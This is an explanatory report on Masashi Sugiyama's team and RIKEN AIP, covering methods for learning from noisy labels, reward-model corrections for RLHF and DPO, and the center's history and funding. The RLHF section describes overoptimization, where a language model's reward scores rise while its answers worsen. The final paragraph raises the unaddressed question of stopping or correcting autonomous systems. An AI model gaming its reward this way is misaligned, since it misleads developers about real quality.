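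Fang and colleagues tested this by changing 40 percent of the labels to other classes at random, and used 1,000 correctly labeled images for validation. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Fixed weights" means weights estimated once, from the losses of a network trained without weights.

| Dataset | Weights from raw images | Fixed weights | Dynamic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 80.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
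| CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 47.4 | 53.7 |

Most of the gain comes from using a network's losses instead of raw images. Updating the weights during training adds 4 to 6 points on the two harder datasets and nothing on the easiest.

Another of their experiments supports Byrd and Lipton. In the Fashion-MNIST training data, two of the ten classes had only one image for every 200 in each of the others, while all classes were equally common in the test data. Training without weights gave 79.1 percent accuracy, and training with the true weights gave 80.2 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Dynamic weighting reached 81.4 percent. If the true weights barely help, dynamic weighting can't be more accurate because it estimates them well. It probably does so much better on wrong labels because a weight near zero effectively removes an example, which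 Byrd and Lipton found still works.

Dynamic weighting is also slow, since it solves an optimization problem to completion for every batch. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version that adjusts each example's previous weight in a few small steps, usually just one. It matches or beats the original's accuracy in much less time, and can estimate the weights with KLIEP or the least-squares method.

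### Co-teaching

Dynamic weighting needs some labels known to be correct, unlike co-teaching, which Han, Yao and colleagues had published two years earlier (*Co-teaching*, 2018). Bo Han was then at the University of Technology Sydney and RIKEN, and Niu and Sugiyama were among his co-authors.

The method depends on the order in which networks learn. A network first picks up patterns that hold across many examples, and only later memorizes the exceptions, including the wrong labels. Early in training, an example with a high loss is therefore more likely to have a wrong label. Co-teaching uses this as follows:

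1. Start two networks with the same design but different random parameters.
2. For each batch of 128 images, have each network compute its loss on every image and select those with the lowest losses.
3. Train each network on the images the other one selected.
4. Select every image at first, then fewer over the first ten passes through the data, until the share left out equals the share of wrong labels.

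When 45 percent of labels are wrong, each network eventually selects about 70 of the 128 images. A single network that selected its own training data would keep reinforcing its early mistakes. Two networks with different starting points make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

Han and colleagues added wrong labels to three standard image datasets in two ways. In symmetric noise, a mislabeled image can be given any other class. In pair noise, all mislabeled images from one class get the same wrong label, as when annotators confuse two similar animals. They trained each network five times, for 200 passes through the data each time. The table gives mean test accuracy, in percent, over the last ten passes.

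| Dataset and noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pair 45% | 56.5 | 0.2 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| MNIST, symmetric 50% | 66.1 | 79.6 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, symmetric 20% | 94.1 | 98.8 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5 | 6.6 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
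| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0 | 1.6 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6 | 61.9 | 52.1 | 54.2 |

MentorNet, in the version tested here, also selects low-loss examples but uses one network. F-correction is more like the team's work on PU learning. It estimates how often each class is mislabeled as each other class and uses those estimates to correct the network's predictions. With 20 percent noise, F-correction performed best on all three datasets. With 45 percent pair noise, it did far worse than ordinary training on all three, because it depends on accurate estimates of the label error rates. Co-teaching is safer when labels are very noisy, but it discards information that a good correction can use.

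Co-teaching uses the share of wrong labels to set how many images to leave out of training. Han and colleagues assumed this share was known, though they suggest estimating it from validation data. On MNIST with 45 percent pair noise, accuracy was 87.6 percent when the share left out matched the true share of wrong labels. It fell to 66.7 percent when half as many images were left out, and to 69.5 percent when 50 percent more were. The best setting they tried was 25 percent above the true share and reached 97.9 percent. They had no theoretical guarantee for the method.

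Co-teaching can't tell a misdiagnosed patient from a correctly diagnosed but unusual one, because the loss can be high for both. It could therefore discard the rare cases that the program most needs to learn. Tests with randomly changed labels don't reveal this problem.

Later methods make better use of the rejected examples. DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi of Salesforce published in 2020, also has two networks sort the data for each other. It then removes the labels that look wrong but keeps the images as unlabeled data, so the networks can still learn from unusual cases.

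### Reward models and human preferences

Developers of language models face both shifted data and wrong labels when they train on human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Eventually the answers stop improving or get worse even though their scores keep rising, which is known as overoptimization.

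In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is trained on the language model's early answers but has to score its later ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as covariate shift, because the language model becomes more or less likely to write certain answers while people's opinion of any given pair of answers stays the same.

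Ackermann and colleagues can calculate the density ratio instead of estimating it, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. If the current model is three times as likely as the original to write one answer in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the weight for that comparison is 3 × 2 = 6. They train the language model for a while, retrain the reward model on the old comparisons with these weights, and then resume training the language model, without collecting new human judgments.

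They used a larger reward model in place of human judges and counted how often it scored the trained model's answer above a reference answer. On a summarization task, two rounds of retraining raised this win rate from 62.9 to 73.6 percent for Pythia 1B, a small language model, averaged over three runs. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it rose from 80.5 to 89.6 percent in a single run. The gains on a chatbot task were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments, the win rate on summarization rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

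It is less clear how much of this comes from the weights. The usual method penalizes the language model for moving too far from its original version, and Ackermann and colleagues also changed this penalty to measure distance from the version at the last retraining. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6 percent with ordinary training, 67.5 percent with the new penalty alone, and 71.7 percent with the full method. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any weighting. The team also had to raise the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them almost equal, because the ratios for whole answers vary so widely. At that power, a weight of 6 becomes 1.002 and a weight of a million 1.014. The theory supports full weights, so the experiments are better evidence for the whole procedure than for the weighting.

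*Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where preference data differ from what users need. For example, helpful answers may be rated highly in the data even if they are harmful, while the developer wants answers that are both helpful and harmless. The method adapts dynamic importance weighting to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. It uses a small set of comparisons from the intended use to determine which training comparisons get more weight.

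Lodkaew and colleagues report a win rate about 4 percent higher than ordinary DPO's across three kinds of shift. The gain was smaller when the shift was between American and Indian cultural judgments, and results got worse as the shift became more severe. The choice of density-ratio estimator made little difference. Other researchers are trying similar corrections. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* applies one to overoptimization in DPO and related methods.

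Preference data also contain many wrong labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of comparisons are wrong. Its five authors work at Harbin Institute of Technology and City University of Hong Kong. The team's member list, on the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project page *Masashi Sugiyama (Ph.D.)*, includes Ackermann and Lodkaew but none of these five.

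Their approach is nevertheless close to the team's: they assume a model of how the labels went wrong and correct the loss for it. Let Δ be the score of the answer labeled as better minus the score of the other, and η the share of wrong labels. The corrected loss is

−log[(exp(Δ) + a)/(exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

With a = 0, this is the ordinary loss, which keeps growing as the model disagrees more strongly with a label, so wrong labels strongly affect training. With η = 0.2, a is 0.25 and the loss never exceeds 1.39. Once the model strongly disagrees with a label, that comparison has almost no further effect on training. Co-teaching also ignores examples with high losses, but it needs a cutoff and a second network.

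The developer still has to choose the value of a, but Wang and colleagues prove that setting it too high does not harm the ideal solution as long as η stays below one half. The theory assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better and that everyone would agree on it if they made no mistakes. When people's tastes differ, the method would treat a minority's preferences as errors.

In their tests, GPT-5 compared the trained model's answers with those the model gave before preference training. After they reversed a further 40 percent of the labels in a set of dialogues, Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 69.8 percent with ordinary DPO and 85.6 percent with the corrected loss. The corrected loss also beat ordinary DPO on summaries with the same share of reversed labels, by 77.2 to 56.1 percent, but Dr.DPO, an earlier robust method, reached 82.9 percent.

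## Directing RIKEN AIP and arguing for AI research in Japan

The Imperfect Information Learning Team is one of several dozen teams at RIKEN AIP. As director, Sugiyama is also responsible for the rest of the center, where most researchers work on other subjects. He has had to argue to the government that the center should stay open.

### Founding and division of labor

RIKEN set up the center in April 2016 as the base for a ten-year AI project funded by Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT). Full-scale work began in fiscal 2017, mainly at a new office in Nihonbashi, a business district of Tokyo.

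In *理化学研究所革新知能統合研究センターの挑戦*, a column for a computing society's magazine, Sugiyama (2017) explained how AIP would complement two existing institutes. Under a national strategy council, three ministries each had an institute working on AI. The industry ministry's AI center, at the research institute AIST, concentrated on industrial uses, while the communications ministry's institute, NICT, built on its research into language processing and the brain. AIP would concentrate on mathematical theory and develop the general techniques that scientists and companies need before they can apply AI.

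Sugiyama gave the center five tasks: explaining how deep learning works and developing its successors, speeding up research in sciences where Japan was already strong, helping with national problems such as healthcare and earthquakes, studying AI's effects on society, and training researchers. He divided the work among three groups. He led the Generic Technology group, which worked on theory. Naonori Ueda led the Goal-Oriented Technology group, which worked on applications, and Koiti Hasida led a group on AI in society, which covered ethics, law and the control of personal data.

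Although theory was the center's specialty, the theory group had fewer teams than the applications group. The 2018 and 2023 figures come from Sugiyama's report to a MEXT committee, *これまでの成果と今後のAIPの在り方について* (2024). The 2025 figures are a count of the teams and research units in RIKEN AIP's July 2025 pamphlet.

| Group | 2018 | 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic Technology | 21 | 13 | 16 |
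| Goal-Oriented Technology | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| AI in Society | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 52 | 36 | 46 |

Sugiyama told the committee that the center at first spread its resources over every field where AI might become important. It then merged small theory teams, moved application funding into fields of growing importance, and brought technical teams into the society group so that its analyses could lead to working systems. In December 2023 the center had 137 full-time researchers, 40 percent of them foreign and 22 percent women, along with 284 visiting scientists and 96 students. Some of them worked at branches in universities such as Tohoku, Kyoto and Kyushu, which helped the center recruit professors and students.

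### The "Advanced AIP" plan and the 2026 reorganization

In the same report, from February 2024, Sugiyama warned that the project's approaching end was leading good researchers to leave and making it hard to hire replacements. He proposed a successor, "Advanced AIP", with three new divisions.

Mathematical Intelligence would continue the theoretical work. One of its aims was to develop models that adapt to each user and reflect differing opinions, rather than a single shared model that gives everyone the most probable answer. Domain Intelligence would apply AI to medicine, natural disasters, physics and biology, and pass the technical problems it encountered to the other two divisions.

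The most ambitious part of the plan was the Physical Intelligence division, which would work toward robots that could assemble and pack goods and carry out laboratory experiments. Sugiyama argued that language models reproduce only some of the brain's functions, and that people learn far more efficiently than AI in the real world. The plan also mentioned using AI to improve traffic control, electricity generation and interest-rate policy.

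The center adopted this structure in 2026. Its 2025 and April 2026 pamphlets show that the change was less radical than the new names suggest. All 14 teams in the Domain group came from the old applications group, as did five of the seven in the Physical group. Of the 17 teams and units in the Mathematical group, 15 came from the old theory group. The total number of teams and units fell from 46 to 38.

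The group on AI in society no longer exists. Its business and economics team and its AI Safety and Reliability Unit moved to the Mathematical group, and its security and privacy team moved to the Physical group. The new pamphlet doesn't list the other three teams. Hasida's own team developed ways for people to control their personal data, Hiroshi Nakagawa's studied AI ethics and law, and Osamu Sakura's studied how people in Japan and other East Asian countries see AI. AIP no longer has a team for this work, though the researchers may be continuing it elsewhere.

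The 2024 plan assigned safety and the ethical, legal and social issues to all three divisions, so Sugiyama may have wanted to spread this work across the center. But most of the work that remains is technical. In 2025 the Safety and Reliability Unit said it studied transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy, and worked with social scientists and humanities scholars. Its 2026 description mentions only privacy and fairness as examples and lists methods from machine learning, computer security and human-computer interaction.

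In July 2025, Sugiyama promised that the center would keep working on "fairness, safety, legal systems, and governance". In his April 2026 message, he mentions safety but not law or governance.

### The 2023 review and the center's funding

Losing the society group also went against the advice of the center's reviewers. An Advisory Council of nine outside experts met in May 2023, and Sugiyama (2024) reported its findings to MEXT in a slide report, *センター全体の概要*. The council called the combination of basic research, applications and work on society "unique and necessary" and judged each of the three groups world-class. It also advised the center to work more actively with the government on AI regulation, because the society group had the expertise.

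The council found that AIP had met its goals and that its research had helped explain recent advances in deep learning, including parts of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Its main criticism was that excellent researchers had no clear path to a permanent post. It also noted a lack of startups from the center's research and a shortage of Japanese doctoral students in computer science, a national problem that one center can do little about. The council considered communication a weakness too, and recommended hiring professionals for it. In early 2024 the center's YouTube channel had more than 250 videos and just over 1,700 subscribers.

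The council's chair, Klaus-Robert Müller of the Technical University of Berlin, co-wrote the 2007 paper on importance-weighted cross-validation with Sugiyama, as well as a chapter in the 2009 book on dataset shift. The other members included the president of NICT and a fellow of AIST, the two institutes whose work AIP was meant to complement. Reviewers in the same field usually know each other, but the praise would carry more weight from a chair without these ties. The criticisms are more convincing, especially since Sugiyama's report confirms the one about careers. It lists 154 people who had left for jobs elsewhere by December 2023, 85 of them postdocs. Sugiyama presented this as a success in training, and many did go on to good university posts, but the departures also fit the council's complaint that the center had little to offer them in the long run.

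The council's most urgent recommendation was to make AIP permanent quickly, with money from the regular operating budget, and to keep it as a separate center. RIKEN was then building TRIP, a program to connect research across its institutes, and the council argued that TRIP would need a strong AI center of its own to draw on. The council also warned that if AIP lost its researchers, it would struggle to return to the same level.

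AIP has survived as a separate center. Its ten-year project ended in March 2026, at the close of the 2025 fiscal year, and Sugiyama had announced in July 2025 that AIP would continue because of its results. He did not say who would pay for it, either then or in his 2026 message. The money most likely comes from RIKEN's own budget, but it is unclear whether AIP now has the permanent funding that the council wanted. The center also asks for donations, which pay for things like young researchers' travel and events for female students rather than its running costs.

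### How much has the center achieved?

Sugiyama's main evidence for the center's success is its growing number of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences. He told MEXT that in 2015, the year before AIP opened, all of Japan had 8 papers at NeurIPS, 9 at ICML and 1 at ICLR. In 2023 AIP alone had 35, 23 and 7. Its NeurIPS total rose to 41 in 2024, according to RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2025), and to 46 in 2025.

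But NeurIPS itself grew about as fast as AI did. It accepted 403 papers in 2015 and 3,218 in its main program in 2023. It accepted 5,290 in 2025, according to the figures RIKEN AIP (2025) published with its list of papers.

| Year | Papers | Accepted at NeurIPS | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 (all of Japan) | 403 | 2.0% |
| 2023 | 35 (AIP) | 3,218 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 46 (AIP) | 5,290 | 0.9% |

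AIP had more than four times as many NeurIPS papers in 2023 as all of Japan had in 2015, but the conference was eight times as large. Other Japanese institutions also publish at NeurIPS, so Japan's share in 2023 was probably well above AIP's 1.1 percent. Sugiyama didn't give the national figure, so his numbers can't show whether Japan's share rose or fell.

It is harder to say how many of these papers exist because of AIP. Visiting scientists outnumbered full-time researchers two to one in 2023, and many of their universities would have supported the same research anyway. On one of the 2025 papers, only one of the three authors, Shinsaku Sakaue, lists AIP, along with the University of Tokyo and the company CyberAgent. The other two list three more institutions between them.

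The credit AIP gets for such a paper depends on the counting method. The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes how a ranking of institutions at another AI conference changed with the method. Sakaue's paper would add one to AIP's total if every institution on it received full credit, one sixth if the institutions split the credit equally, and nothing if only the first author's institution counted. AIP's total of 46 gives full credit for every paper.

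In the 2024 report, Sugiyama lists PiCO's honorable mention among the results of the partial-label research that he and Gang Niu represent, though he did not co-write PiCO.

The center's total output is less impressive than its NeurIPS papers. It published 749 papers and books in fiscal 2019, 302 in 2021 and 462 in 2022. Sugiyama blamed the drop on the pandemic, which forced organizers to cancel conferences. The center also had fewer teams by 2022, and output per team had recovered to 12.8, not far below the 14.4 of 2019.

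Studies of Japan as a whole suggest that AIP has not changed the country's position much. Kumi Kamata, a researcher at a government institute, examined 1,589 papers from AAAI 2020, another large AI conference. *AI 分野の遅れ鮮明に 世界最大学会発表２％のみ* (2024) reports that about 2 percent had a first author who appeared to be Japanese, against 57 percent who appeared to be Chinese. Nikkei Asia's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports that in a ranking by Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, Japan fell from sixth place in 2019 to ninth in 2021 by number of AI papers, and was eighteenth for quality. These figures end about five years after AIP opened, so they don't cover its later growth.

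Japan seems to do somewhat better in research that uses AI as a tool. JST, a Japanese government science agency, reported on a 2025 survey in which Japan had only 302 papers over five years, compared with China's 3,508. But on average, each country's papers were cited 58 percent more than the world average for their fields. The survey named Sugiyama among the leading Japanese researchers.

The government was also paying for the center's applied work, which conference papers barely cover. The center's AI Medical Engineering Team helped develop a system that checks fetal ultrasound scans for heart defects. The system has regulatory approval, and RIKEN AIP's *Current Activities* (2026) presents it as one of the center's main results on social problems. Other teams worked with the tutoring company Yoyogi Seminar on software that grades written exam answers, and with the railway company JR East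 on monitoring track equipment.

### Sugiyama on Japan's place in AI

Sugiyama gave his fullest public account of Japan's position in SYORYU's spring 2024 interview, *AIが社会に与える影響と私たちの向き合い方*. He said that American companies such as IBM, Microsoft and Google had driven AI forward since the 1990s, while modern AI attracted little attention in Japan until the 2010s. Japan had therefore started late, he said, but was catching up. Falling publication rankings make that claim doubtful for research, but they don't refute it, because he was also talking about the use of AI.

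He was less upbeat the next year, when the Nikkei newspapers asked him to comment three times in about a month. According to RIKEN AIP's summary (2025), in January 2025 he discussed the rise of Chinese institutions and how hard it is for Japanese organizations to stay competitive. On January 28 he commented on an analysis of papers at three major AI conferences. RIKEN AIP (2025) announced that comment without quoting it, but its annual report (RIKEN AIP, 2025) gives the article's headline, which was about the rapid rise of South Korea and other Asian countries.

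Sugiyama's third comment, on February 6, was about Chinese researchers in the United States. In 2022, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers there had a first degree from a Chinese university, up from 27 percent in 2019. He said talented young Chinese researchers were clearly helping American companies and institutions advance, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. AIP competes for the same people. Sugiyama had told MEXT that the center attracted young researchers from abroad, mainly from Asia. It can hardly do without them because there are few Japanese doctoral students to hire.

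Sugiyama proposes that Japan compete by relying on theory. In the February 2024 report, he noted that large models need large resources and argued that Japan should build on its theoretical research until it had original technology that nobody else could imitate. He also wanted AI that needs less computing power and specializes in particular fields. He named the center's theoretical analysis of deep learning and its pioneering work on weakly supervised learning as its strengths.

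Shun-ichi Amari, an honorary researcher at RIKEN and a pioneer of the mathematics of neural networks, holds a similar view. In October 2026, he argued that Japan should study the principles of AI and stay out of a contest over data and computing power (吳, 2026, *日本AI發展避開規模戰 甘利俊一倡「理論」為核心*). He pointed out that developers keep making models larger without understanding why this works, and he expects the gains to run out eventually, though nobody knows when.

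The argument is weakened by how easily theory can be copied. Sugiyama's team publishes its methods at open conferences, and a company in California can use a corrected loss function as soon as its engineers read the paper. A country could still benefit from having the people who understand the theory best, since they can adapt it and find the next result sooner. That benefit depends on their staying, however, and Sugiyama told the same committee that they were leaving.

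Other Japanese developers still aim to build large models. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup, has decided to pretrain its own, doing the costly main stage of training itself instead of adapting someone else's model. Theory and model building can support each other, because theorists need models to study and developers need cheaper ways to train them. But if the gains from scale continue for many years, a country that has only theory will depend on foreign models.

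In the 2024 interview, Sugiyama also said that Japanese manufacturers had an opportunity in hardware, because robots, sensors and other devices lagged behind software, which was advancing quickly around the world. He added that companies everywhere had noticed the same market. The Physical Intelligence group fits this argument, since most of its teams work on robots or on machines that perceive and act in the real world.

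Sugiyama said that Japan's workforce is shrinking and that the country must hand over as much work as possible to AI or it will be unable to maintain its society. He expected AI to take over much office work, while skilled manual work would have to wait for better robots. He advised engineers to spend about 80 percent of their study time on their own specialty and 20 percent on AI and similar subjects, because he thinks new ideas come from experts in different fields working together.

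### What the center means by safety

In the same interview, Sugiyama described generative AI as the result of steady progress rather than a sudden leap. ChatGPT predicts the next word, as earlier language models did, but it learned from far more text. He said nobody had added a special mechanism to make it clever, yet it suddenly seemed so, and some people found that frightening. Amari is more worried, because larger models can gain abilities that smaller ones lack and nobody can fully explain why. He sees risks that are hard to foresee.

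Sugiyama doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. His closest remarks came at a Korean-Japanese webinar in October 2022, where he said his goal was AI that works and learns alongside people. He conceded that people can't handle medical innovation or prepare for natural disasters perfectly, but argued that this was no reason to leave such tasks to machines. "We must learn to collaborate with AI," he said (Kim, 2022, *Experts define goal of AI tech development as cooperation with humans*).

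At RIKEN AIP, "safety" mostly means that a system resists attacks, protects private data, treats people fairly and works reliably when conditions change. The center's *About AIP* says the Mathematical Intelligence Group's job is to improve AI's "reliability, interpretability, and safety". Some of this research, such as the work on reward models by Sugiyama's team, is also relevant to controlling advanced AI.

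The center's goals make the question of control more pressing. In its 2024 plan for Physical Intelligence, the center aimed for general-purpose AI that could work anywhere in the real world, and its 2026 pamphlet describes systems that gather their own data and decide for themselves how to act. The plan made safety a shared task of all three divisions but defined it as AI security. It did not discuss how people would stop or correct such a system if it pursued the wrong goal.
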